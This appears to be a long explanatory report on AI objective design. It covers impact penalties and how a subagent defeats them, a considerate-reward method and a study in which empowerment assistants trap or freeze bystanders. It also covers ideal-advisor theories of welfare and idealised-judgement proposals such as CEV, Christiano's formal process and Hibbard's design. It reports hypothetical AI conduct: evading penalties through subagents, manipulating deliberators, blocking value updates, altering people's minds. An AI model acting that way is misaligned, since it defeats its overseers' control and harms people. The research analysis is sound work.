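Armstrong concluded that the argument damages AUP more than it damages relative reachability, because AUP relies on its penalty for gains to limit the AI's power, and a subagent undoes that penalty.

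### Could the formula count the subagent too?

A designer might add the subagent's attainable utility to A's, but would first have to define what a subagent is and what it could have done. In the gridworld, the subagent could be a machine that only rolls straight ahead, or even a boulder that A pushes down the corridor. A's attainable utility is what A could achieve if it switched goals, but this definition makes no sense for a boulder, which can't choose a goal or a direction.

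The laws of physics determine both the boulder's path, through its momentum, and the machine's path, through its program, so it is hard to see why "what it could do" should have meaning for only one of them. People face a similar question when a child breaks a vase, and their answer depends on the child's age and many other factors, none of which appear in the AUP formula.

If the objective counts everyone's abilities, its designers don't have to decide whose to include, but people's abilities then count too. An AI that incurs a penalty whenever anyone becomes better able to achieve an auxiliary goal has a reason to prevent people from becoming more capable.

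Another option is to measure events instead of abilities, and penalise the AI if someone presses the red button rather than if A could press it. With the never-acted baseline, A can't use a subagent to avoid this penalty, because the penalty isn't defined in terms of A. However, the designer must again list what matters. A short list leaves things out, and Armstrong expected that a long enough one would stop the AI from doing anything.

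### Turner's replies

Turner agreed that an AI can make the formal measure of its power stop reflecting its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in measuring impact. But Turner noted that the example gives A a very wide choice of actions, including writing any program into another machine. The agents in the AUP experiments could do nothing like this, so those results are not evidence for or against the problem.

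In 2020 Turner proposed using the AI's own task as the auxiliary goal. An AI seeks power in order to do better at its task, the reasoning goes, so it should gain nothing from a trick that leaves it no better at that task. The revised penalty is

λ × max(0, E[V* after a] − E[V* after the no-op]) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, no-op)),

where every value is for the task reward R. It leaves out the reward that the action earns immediately, so that the AI can still profit from its work, and it ignores losses. The denominator is the cost of wasting one step.

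Turner tried this in the off-switch gridworld. AUP without planning had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, and the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. But the new formula also penalizes walking to the goal. In the corridor from the start of this report, each step straight towards the goal incurs a penalty of about λ, because the numerator and denominator are nearly equal. A robot 10 steps from its goal would set off only if λ were below about 0.1, and one 100 steps away only if λ were below about 0.006. The agent in the gridworld may have left the switch alone at higher settings only because the penalty for walking to the goal outweighed the reward.

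Critics further objected that the revised penalty ignores losses and covers only one goal, so an AI may break any vase that its task doesn't need. They also found it unclear what it would mean to work well at curing cancer without becoming better able to cure cancer.

The change also doesn't solve the problem of subagents. Armstrong answered that the penalty is still zero whenever A does nothing, and that A can keep its measured ability level until the subagent takes over. He added that the underlying fault is that an AI can alter V* by restricting its own future actions, as the robot did when it locked its docking clamp. Turner basically agreed. The problem had remained after every other improvement to the method, which Turner took as some evidence that it was hard, though not strong evidence, since earlier objections that looked fatal had turned out to have fixes.

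More recent work approaches subagents through corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an AI's reward so that the AI loses reward by creating any agent that won't accept updates, or that might create others that won't. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but the boulder case makes such a list hard to draw up. Nayebi extends a corrigibility guarantee to AIs that create further agents, and bounds the chance of a violation even when the AI has learned its objectives with small errors. The same paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified arbitrarily would ever break the rules, though checking over a fixed, finite period is feasible. An AI's overseers would presumably face the same limit with a subagent whose program could be anything.

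### Rewarding the AI for what others can do next

*Be Considerate* drops the stand-in and counts other agents directly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the AI, when it finishes, an extra reward of

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′),

where s′ is the state it leaves behind, each V is a value function that someone else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The weight α₂ is a "caring coefficient", and α₁ does the same job for the AI's own reward. The value functions can belong to agents with quite different bodies from the AI's, and they needn't assume perfect play. The designer doesn't even have to say how many agents there are.

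In one experiment, the AI and another agent each had to build a box in a factory, and they shared the only key. The other agent followed a fixed set of rules. The table shows what each earned after training, with α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
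| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key reduces the AI's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so the AI returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. A very small weight was enough to prevent most of the harm, and large weights were less useful. In a version where the second agent arrived after the first had left, an AI with a high α₂ gave up 12 in reward to carry in extra wood, although the newcomer could have fetched it with no greater loss.

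With several people, the weights also determine whose interests come first when they conflict. In another test, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 each time someone walks through. If the AI gives the owner no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

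The AI would also have built the fence at a weight of 1 if the owner's loss had been written as 200 instead of 20. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards have no common scale, and that a designer may struggle to find coefficients that correct for this. Attainable utilities for simple goals run from 0 to 1 for everyone, which partly avoids the problem, but a goal someone desperately wants then counts the same as one they barely care about.

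The rule for combining the possible agents' interests matters as much as the weights. When the AI had to leave a doll somewhere for the next agent to play with, averaging over the possible agents made it put the doll close to most of them. A worst-case rule made it choose the best spot for whoever had the furthest to walk. A rule that counted only losses made it leave the doll where it was, because any move would have left one agent worse off.

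The method suits an AI that finishes before anyone else arrives, like a robot that cleans while the family is out. If the AI expects to leave things worse for others, it may delay finishing, because the extra term applies only at the end. The designer doesn't have to list the agents, but someone must still supply a realistic distribution of value functions, which the paper leaves open.

### Helping one person at another's expense

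Most empowerment assistants have been designed and tested with a single user, which is a strange restriction for homes and hospitals. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes life much easier for their caregivers.

The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, November 2025) tests what happens to a bystander. Its gridworlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The two simulated people take the shortest path to a goal square, and in some grids must first pick up a key. They aren't competing, because each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the goal at once.

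The assistant didn't know anyone's goal. The researchers trained it on four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance measure from *AvE*, the number of squares the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's later position. They calculated all four as if the user moved at random. The researchers then varied what the assistant could do.

- It walks around and can push or pull boxes. It pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, shutting the bystander in. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside.
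- It can push but not pull. It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.
- It has no body and can move any box. The bystander again lost influence.
- It can also freeze the bystander for four steps. It used this power more and more as training went on.

In each of these grids, all four objectives significantly reduced the bystander's empowerment. None of them directly rewards harm, but people in these worlds can't walk through one another, so a stuck bystander is out of the user's way, which probably explains the freezing. In the hallway case, the assistant has no reason to pull the box back because its objective gives the bystander no weight.

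Yang and colleagues also generated 110 variants of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including layouts where the two people wanted different things. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there.

The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in all 110 variants, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such harm would occur elsewhere. The researchers had designed the grid with a narrow passage and a user trapped in a corner, and they say that disempowerment doesn't happen in every layout. The variants do show that the harm didn't depend on a conflict between the two people's goals. It came from a bottleneck that the assistant could close. Real buildings, waiting lists and shared budgets have many bottlenecks too, though the study tested only movement through space.

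The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Across the 106 layouts, it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest, which was better than they had expected. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant of their own. In one layout they examined closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

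Whether the user's loss counts as a failure depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open. Someone who has paid for a mobility aid may reasonably expect it to put them first, but a hospital that buys one robot for a whole ward would probably want something closer to the sum.

An assistant that maximizes the sum can also sacrifice the bystander when the user gains enough. If both people have 2 bits and an action gives the user 3 more while taking both of the bystander's, the total rises from 4 to 5, but Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, with ξ = 1, would fall. Under either objective, the assistant needs to know who is present and what each person can do, which Yang and colleagues doubt is realistic with many bystanders.

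## Using a better-informed self as the standard of what is good for someone

We can measure what people are able to achieve without knowing whether achieving it would be good for them. Someone who can order any dish on a menu may want the one that will make them ill. Many philosophers define what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right, by starting from what that person wants and correcting for ignorance. The hypothetical agent in these definitions is a better-informed version of the person.

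The simplest account of what is good for you, that it is whatever you want, fails when you are mistaken about the thing you want. An online essay co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The account also misses good things that you don't yet want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has no desire to try it.

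A *full-information account* replaces what you want with what you would want if you knew and vividly understood all the relevant facts. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one preferred by people who know both. Later versions differ in how they idealize the person. Richard Brandt counts the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. David Lewis requires only that the person imagine each option accurately. Michael Smith adds coherence, asking what you would want if your desires also formed a unified whole.

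The definition imagines the person with full information, and this change can remove a need that the definition was supposed to capture. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but your fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Philosophers call this mistake the *conditional fallacy*. The same problem arose with the informed agent at the safe, which had no use for the note because it already knew the code.

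### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton's version in *Moral Realism* (1986) is designed to avoid this mistake, according to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved self, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows the laws of nature and every fact about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want to want if it were in A's actual position, not on what A+ wants for itself. For example, A+ has no use for more information because it already has all of it, but it may well want A to seek more.

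Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a familiar drink, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and the dehydration worse. Clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness, though Lonnie-Plus also knows that Lonnie wouldn't enjoy them much. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

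These accounts are called *ideal-advisor theories*. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics consider the change of question an improvement.

In Railton's view, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus's wish follows from those facts and doesn't itself make the liquids good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If physics gives an event a probability of one fifth, a perfectly informed person will be one-fifth confident that it will happen, but that confidence doesn't explain the probability. The facts about Lonnie also explain what happens to him. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests.

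Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account is less convincing for things that are good in themselves. Clear liquids are only a means to health. Suppose that David, also miserable abroad, feels like turning on the radio, which has nothing but dull news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that David-Plus would want him to go, and finds a problem with each answer:

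- If we must already know that music is good for David, the account is circular.
- If we can tell from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present attitudes. The account then also misses people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If we can tell from tastes that David would acquire only by becoming David-Plus, it is unclear why they should matter to a David who doesn't have them.

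Railton could answer the first two points. A definition isn't circular just because we can't predict what it will imply in a given case. And Railton claimed only that a person's good is independent of what anyone believes about it, not that it is independent of their psychology. Lonnie's existing tastes are among the facts that make something good for him. The third point is harder to answer, and Connie Rosati had raised a version of it thirty years earlier.

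Most other objections concern the same choices that arose in defining imagined optimal agents: what the advisor knows, when and in what order the advisor learned it, and how far the advisor's abilities exceed the person's.

### What the advisor would have to know

Lonnie-Plus needs some medical knowledge and a good understanding of Lonnie's stomach. An advisor helping someone decide whether to become a monk or a parent would need to know what it is like to live each life.

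Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that a better-informed self is unworkable as a standard of what is good for someone. The argument is that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. For example, you might have had your first kiss with any of several people, but after kissing one of them, you can't find out what a first kiss with any of the others would have been like. An advisor therefore can't have the first-hand knowledge of all of them that it would need to compare them.

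Some philosophers reject the first premise. *Against utilitarianism*, an online survey of the dispute, describes a thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that an advisor can know what a life is like as a set of facts, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. This is plausible for many decisions. For example, a doctor can know that a drug relieves pain without having taken it. It is less plausible for parenthood, since parents often say that no description prepared them for it.

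Others accept that the advisor's knowledge will be imperfect but deny that this matters. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the same survey describes, thinks the advisor's ranking of lives should be accurate but need not be perfectly precise. The survey adds that any method of moral judgement can go wrong, so demanding infallibility would rule out every moral theory.

That reply works well if the advisor is a way of finding out what is good for someone. It works less well if the advisor's verdict defines what is good, because the verdict then cannot be wrong. crazy88 and a co-author draw the same distinction, and conclude that some objections that defeat a definition may do little harm to a method of estimation.

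A third reply requires less information. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Rosati, suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli similarly rejects the perfectly informed self as untenable and defends the preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. How much information they need may vary with the person and the choice. This standard avoids requiring impossible knowledge, but someone has to decide how much information is enough, and a fact just beyond that limit might have changed the conclusion about what is good for the person.

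David Velleman raised a different problem about knowledge in a 1988 critique of Brandt. The same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, which may produce different desires. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 people in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. The patient could also watch a film of someone's recovery or talk to the widow of someone who died. All of this information is accurate, but the patient might agree to the operation after watching the film and refuse it after talking to the widow.

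The best reply is to exclude presentations that distort what the option would be like. A film that shows only easy recoveries would probably be excluded. But several accurate presentations may remain, and even an advisor who receives them all must receive them in some order.

### The order of experience and the age of the advisor

Suppose the advisor lives through every possible life, one after another. If earlier lives affect how it experiences later ones, its final verdict may depend on the order. Ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and the requirement of full information doesn't specify which order to use.

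Railton recognizes a version of this difficulty. We can often say how one new fact would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. By adding facts one at a time, we might work out what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton admits that this assumes the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, and calls that "a big 'if'".

Sobel thinks the most promising way around the problem is an advisor with amnesia. The advisor forgets each life before starting the next, so it experiences each one fresh, and recovers all its memories at the end. Sobel still sees two difficulties. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, especially for someone who also remembers a thousand others, so the advisor may misjudge what the life was like. The process might also drive the advisor mad.

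*Against utilitarianism* dismisses the worry that the advisor would go mad, on the grounds that it treats an ideal judge like an ordinary human. A theorist could stipulate that the advisor stays sane. But crazy88 and the co-author point out that perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person could go through the process and stay sane, in which case the stipulation would leave that person without an advisor. The memory problem is more serious because it arises even if the advisor stays sane.

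Another option is to accept that there may be no single answer. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some of your informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable for you. A theory of what is good for people might still be useful despite unclear cases, just as the word "bald" is. Railton likewise allows that several alternatives may be equally good for someone.

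This works well if the unclear cases are rare. But the order of experience probably matters most when two lives would shape a person in very different ways, as with the monk and the parent. If all such pairs are incomparable, the theory can guide choices like whether to drink clear liquids, but not the decisions people find hardest.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection concerns when the idealisation begins. A woman's informed self at 20 may want her to take risks that her informed self at 60 would advise against. Railton defines what is good for someone relative to a particular time, which settles what is good for her at each age but not whether she should sign a contract at 20 that binds her at 60.

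According to crazy88 and a co-author, the obvious responses all have drawbacks. Choosing one age looks arbitrary. Combining the verdicts requires a rate for trading one self's wishes against another's. The claim that all the selves would agree is substantial and needs its own defence. The essay is mainly about *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to base an AI's goals on idealised human wishes. For that purpose, the writers suggest simulating versions of the person from different times and letting them vote and trade. They think such a parliament could give a useful estimate of what someone values, but may not be adequate as a definition, because the result would depend on which versions were included. For example, if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament made up mostly of insane versions of that person.

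### When the advisor is too unlike the person

Rosati's first argument is that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. The better-informed self who acts as their advisor needs abilities that the actual person may lack, and acquiring them may change what the advisor cares about. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but if the actual person has little empathy, they may be unmoved by what the advisor wants for them. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and is told to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would like them to.

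The pie example is weak against Railton. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want in Lonnie's position, with Lonnie's tastes, so an advisor who loved chocolate should still tell the chocolate-hater to order something else. The empathy example is stronger because the advisor's new capacity for empathy could change what it wants for the person, not just what it would enjoy itself. The advisor might want the person to make sacrifices for their friends, even though the person would never see the point of doing so.

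Railton concedes in a footnote that A+ may be psychologically unable to set its own desires aside. He treats this as a measurement problem, like a survey whose questions change people's opinions, and calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for it. We can correct for a thermometer that slightly warms the water because we have other ways to study heat, but we have no independent measure of what an informed person would want if becoming informed hadn't changed them.

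Sobel, who by 2009 was defending idealisation, thinks critics exaggerate how alien an informed preference is. If you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, the flavour suits you even though you don't want it now. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good without worrying that the answer will give them new desires. These cases show that something can be good for a person who doesn't yet want it, but in both, the information changes what the person wants to eat and not the rest of their character. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives a more cautious version of the intuition behind desire-based accounts, which is that the standards for judging your life must not be completely alien to your own goals.

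Rosati also doubts that the advisor is possible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, it takes a different sort of person to fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no stable personality with which to prefer one.

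Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it can't exist. In a second thesis described in *Against utilitarianism*, Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different viewpoints. Remembering how each life felt would help the advisor understand it. But the advisor would still need a point of view from which to weigh the memories, and the theory doesn't specify whose it should be.

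Sobel adds that an advisor accustomed to perfection might regard its ordinary self with pity or contempt, and conclude that this self would be better off dead. People sometimes take a similar view of their own lives after a severe brain injury, because they compare them with their lives before it. The advisor's verdict would then reflect how much it would lose by becoming its ordinary self, rather than how good the person's life is.

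Railton's question gives some protection against the advisor's contempt for an ordinary life, since an advisor who really imagined being in the person's position would imagine having ordinary expectations too. A theorist could also treat the contempt as a bias. In experiments, people typically weigh a loss about two to two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain. An advisor that judged lives directly, rather than as losses from its own position, would have no reason to despise an ordinary one. But full knowledge and skill at choosing means don't remove this bias by themselves, so the theorist would have to add its removal to the list of improvements and justify doing so.

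### Why correct anyone's desires?

In 2005, David Enoch asked what could justify any of these improvements. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery in your watch, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. You would have no such reason if the watch's reading determined the time, because whatever it showed would be correct, even with a flat battery.

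Enoch argues that ideal-advisor theorists cannot defend informed attitudes as more reliable than ignorant ones, because they hold that a person's attitudes determine what is good for that person, which leaves no independent truth for those attitudes to track. If they use actual desires, they must say that drinking bleach is good for someone who wants to drink it. If they use idealised desires, they get better answers but seem to have chosen the idealisation because it gives those answers.

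People try to imagine an option fully when they wonder whether it would be good for them, and Lewis took this as support for idealising. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume there is an independent fact to discover. He makes an exception for theorists who reject that assumption and propose a revised concept of value. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all meant their theories in roughly this way, so Enoch's conclusion applies to fewer of the theories he targets than it first appears to.

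Sobel's main reply is that there is a fact to track, namely what the option would really be like, and that this isn't a fact about value. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best can clean the person's palate between samples and vary the order, so that each taste is an accurate guide to the flavour. The tester can do this without any idea of which flavour should win. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture isn't fully a desire for the real thing. For example, a person who reaches for bleach, thinking it is water, wants water.

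This is a convincing reason to correct mistakes about an option, but it does not justify everything that theorists have given the advisor, such as unlimited intelligence or perfectly coherent desires. Sobel accepts that it justifies an idealisation only to the extent that the idealisation provides an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. But according to the 1994 argument about first kisses, no advisor could have such a forecast for every option. Rosati had also contrasted the ice-cream test with choosing a life, since people can cleanse the palate between flavours but can't remove the effects of one life before trying another. The defence therefore works best for limited choices like Lonnie's.

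Enoch restated the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. The theorist still has to explain why some of a person's responses count and others don't.

### Nobody has picked the procedure for us

Even if some idealisation is justified, someone has to choose which one. Suppose a man can spend the next ten years on his music or on caring for his sick brother. Even if he knows every fact about both options, he may still be torn, because the facts don't determine how much each should count. A theorist could let him reflect calmly at home or at his brother's bedside, strengthen his imagination or his empathy, and give him a year or a century to decide. Each seems like an improvement, but different choices might lead him to opposite conclusions.

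He could choose the procedure himself, using his present views about how to reflect. But he may be as torn about methods as he is about his brother. His views about methods may also be mistaken, for example if he trusts a guru who discourages questions. And it is unclear why a preference about how to think should overrule his love for his brother, since both are attitudes he has.

Choosing the procedure for idealising a person by asking which one his idealised self would choose is circular, because that self can't be defined without a procedure. His approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, since a cult's training can make recruits grateful for it. Adding more reflection doesn't help, because even if the procedure included a thousand years of thought, a longer one might have found a mistake in it.

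One reply is that the procedures may give the same result. They do in Lonnie's case, since more knowledge, better imagination and greater coherence would all lead him to the clear liquids. If their results differ in other cases, we can accept some vagueness and rely on what nearly all of them have in common. Hardly any version of the man would advise him to spend the ten years counting bricks. Such agreement is enough to show that people can be wrong about what is good for them, but it may not help him decide between his music and his brother.

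Even if all the procedures agree, he still has to decide how far to follow the imagined selves they produce. If every procedure turned him into someone who no longer cared about his brother, he could take that as a discovery about what he really values or as a reason to distrust the procedures. He can't settle which it is just by knowing what he would want after the change.

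## Turning idealised judgement into an AI's objective

A designer who puts an ideal advisor into an AI's objective has to specify a procedure that a program can compute or at least estimate, whereas a philosopher can leave the choice of procedure open. A chess program cannot use an instruction to make good moves, but given a rule for recognising won positions, it can search for them, even though no computer can search every game to the end. Several designers have looked for a similar rule for human wishes. Their AI would predict what people would conclude under stated conditions and act on the prediction.

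*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommends idealised preferences as a basis for machine ethics. Asking people for their values works badly. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recounts experiments in which men chose between photographs of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred that face.

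### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the best-known design. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI builds a predictive model of each person and estimates what they would want after four changes.

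- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking more cleverly.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
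- They have "grown up farther together". The model includes their influence on each other, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The ideal result is what would happen if someone actually gave a person new knowledge, let them think for a year, or watched their opinions develop over fifty years. The AI only has to estimate the predictable parts of that result. For example, it might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would end up agreeing with a proposal.

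The extrapolation has no fixed stopping point. Yudkowsky instead describes three ways its result can become less trustworthy. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one.

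Where people disagree, the strength of their preferences counts as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

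Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky largely withdrew them from the starting design. CEV is meant to run first and then determine what replaces it, which might be a constitution, another AI or nothing at all. If every change required a compromise, people could never get rid of a bad rule about compromise, because removing it would also require one.

Asking an idealised self to choose the idealisation is circular. The design deals with this by having the programmers supply a starting procedure. The AI uses it to estimate which procedure people would prefer, then repeats the step with that procedure until the answer stops changing. But different starting procedures may lead to different final answers. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as the answer is a good one to live with, so the programmers' choice of starting procedure could still affect everything that follows.

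As a last check, the programmers might appoint someone to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. This is hard to do well, because a person who vetoes whatever shocks them could block moral progress, which CEV is supposed to allow. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have rejected the America of 2000, some of them because of its racial equality. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it, and they should make no more than three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

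Nobody has built such a system, and its supporters don't recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, proposes starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would probably have to run on top of a system that understands what people mean, and that system would depend on one that can learn goals.

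### A goal defined by a simulated deliberation

CEV is described in ordinary language, and phrases such as "know more" leave much open to interpretation. Christiano (2012) tried to remove this ambiguity in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano's proposal defines the AI's utility as the output of a particular hypothetical process.

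1. Record what a person perceives and does, and define the person as the simplest program consistent with that record.
2. Place this simulated person in a favourable imaginary environment with access to powerful computing resources.
3. Let them deliberate for as long as it should take their views to settle. The definition can allow an enormous amount of time because nobody has to wait for the result.
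4. Use their final answer as the measure of utility. In one version the answer is a single number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

The definition is precise enough that someone could write a program that would eventually print the answer. No real computer could run this program, so the AI would have to reason about its output, much as a mathematician can estimate a sum without adding every term.

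This approach lets designers postpone most of the philosophy. They don't need a theory of what is good, because the simulated person has far more time to look for one. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is similarly unconvinced that designers must settle decision theory themselves rather than delegate it to an AI.

Christiano offered the 2012 definition as perhaps the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and it could still go wrong in several ways.

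- The AI may be able to gain power without being able to work out what the definition implies. Predicting rivals and markets is useful for gaining power, but predicting the end of an imaginary deliberation is not.
- The deliberators live in conditions unlike any real person's. Isolation, social pressure or a very persuasive but mistaken idea could distort their views, and thousands of years of further thought might build on the mistake.
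- The AI might influence the answer. It can't reach into the simulation, but the deliberators may try to work out how it behaves in order to judge it. It could then behave in whatever way leads them to choose an easy standard. This wouldn't work if they ignored its behaviour when setting the standard.

Critics argue that because we can already name such failures, the output can't be a definition of human values. The deliberators could presumably name them too and take precautions. But those precautions depend on the judgement that the process might distort, so they protect less well against a slow change that the deliberators come to approve of.

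A later version of the proposal defines utility through predictions about people in futures that the AI could actually bring about, where the AI protects them while they think. Each person can hand the decision to a slightly later, better-informed person. The AI then mostly needs to answer questions about ordinary people, which should be easier than predicting the outcome of an imaginary deliberation.

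The drawback is that these judges have a stake in the verdict. If they report that things went wrong earlier, the AI will choose another path and their own future will never happen. A judge who understands this may falsely report that all is well. The 2012 deliberators don't have this reason to lie, since they know they are only hypothetical.

### Whose values, and on what date?

The two versions differ partly in when the judging takes place. Hibbard makes this date an explicit part of the formula. The AI learns a model of society that includes a model of every person. To evaluate a possible future, it shows the model of each person, as they are on one date, an interactive simulation of life on another. The modelled person explores it and gives it a score between 0 and 1. In simplified form,

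utility of a future = average over people of (score that the person, as they are at time x, gives to life at time t).

Suppose the AI can build a park, operate on people's brains so that they are delighted with everything, or carry out a reform that people don't yet want but will come to see as just. The scores might be as follows.

| Future | Score from people as they are today | Score from people as they will be then |
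|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brain operation | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Reform | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If x is the future date, the AI performs the operation. Hibbard's 2001 proposal for an AI that learns from signs of human happiness was open to this problem, and he later recognised that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. If x is today, changing people's minds can't raise the score, so the AI builds the park. But if x stays fixed at today's date forever, the AI never carries out the reform. We wouldn't want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world, and our descendants may feel the same about our prejudices.

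Hibbard therefore moves the date forward as time passes. The AI always plans using people's current values, which it regularly relearns. It builds the park now and carries out the reform once people have changed their minds.

An AI that plans using today's scores expects the reform to be worth only 0.4, so it has a reason to prevent the next update or to keep people from changing their minds. Hibbard makes updating part of the AI's definition, so the AI can't decide against it, and develops a more elaborate design to keep it that way. An AI that can't avoid the update might still influence what people think before it happens.

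The simulated visit covers only a short interval, so a future that looks pleasant during it could be about to collapse. The visit also lets people see a life without living it, and Sobel thought that judging a life sometimes requires living it. Hibbard expects people to at least recognise catastrophes, which is plausible if the catastrophe is visible during the visit.

### Putting the judge in a prompt

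With language models, a designer can state the whole objective in a sentence. Oleg Trott's *Alignment* proposes telling a very capable model to do what some person, as they were before superintelligent AI existed, would have wanted after careful thought. The past date is the main safeguard, because the AI can't change what the person would have wanted then by manipulating them now. The AI also receives no rewards that it could get by tricking people.

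The model might also not follow the instruction. A comment on the post points out that a model trained only to predict internet text will continue a prompt with whatever would probably come next on the internet. If the prompt asks for plans for a working fusion power plant, the most likely continuation is fiction or a mistake, because nobody has published working plans. This objection applies less to a model further trained to follow instructions, but its designers then have to make sure that the training produced the intended goal and not a similar one.

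The sentence also leaves most choices open. "Carefully" could mean an afternoon or a century, and the instruction doesn't specify what the person may learn in the meantime. Whoever builds the AI chooses the person, although Trott would add other respected people to guard against one person's mistakes. The table compares the judges in these designs.

| Design | What the judge knows | Date of the judge's values | How able the judge is |
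|---|---|---|---|
| CEV, as restated by Arbital | Everything the AI knows | Today, extrapolated forward | Can consider every argument, with better self-knowledge and self-control |
| Christiano's 2012 process | Whatever long study can reveal | Date of the recording, then very long reflection | A human mind with a powerful computer |
| The later version | What people learn as they live | A series of later dates | Human, with an AI's protection |
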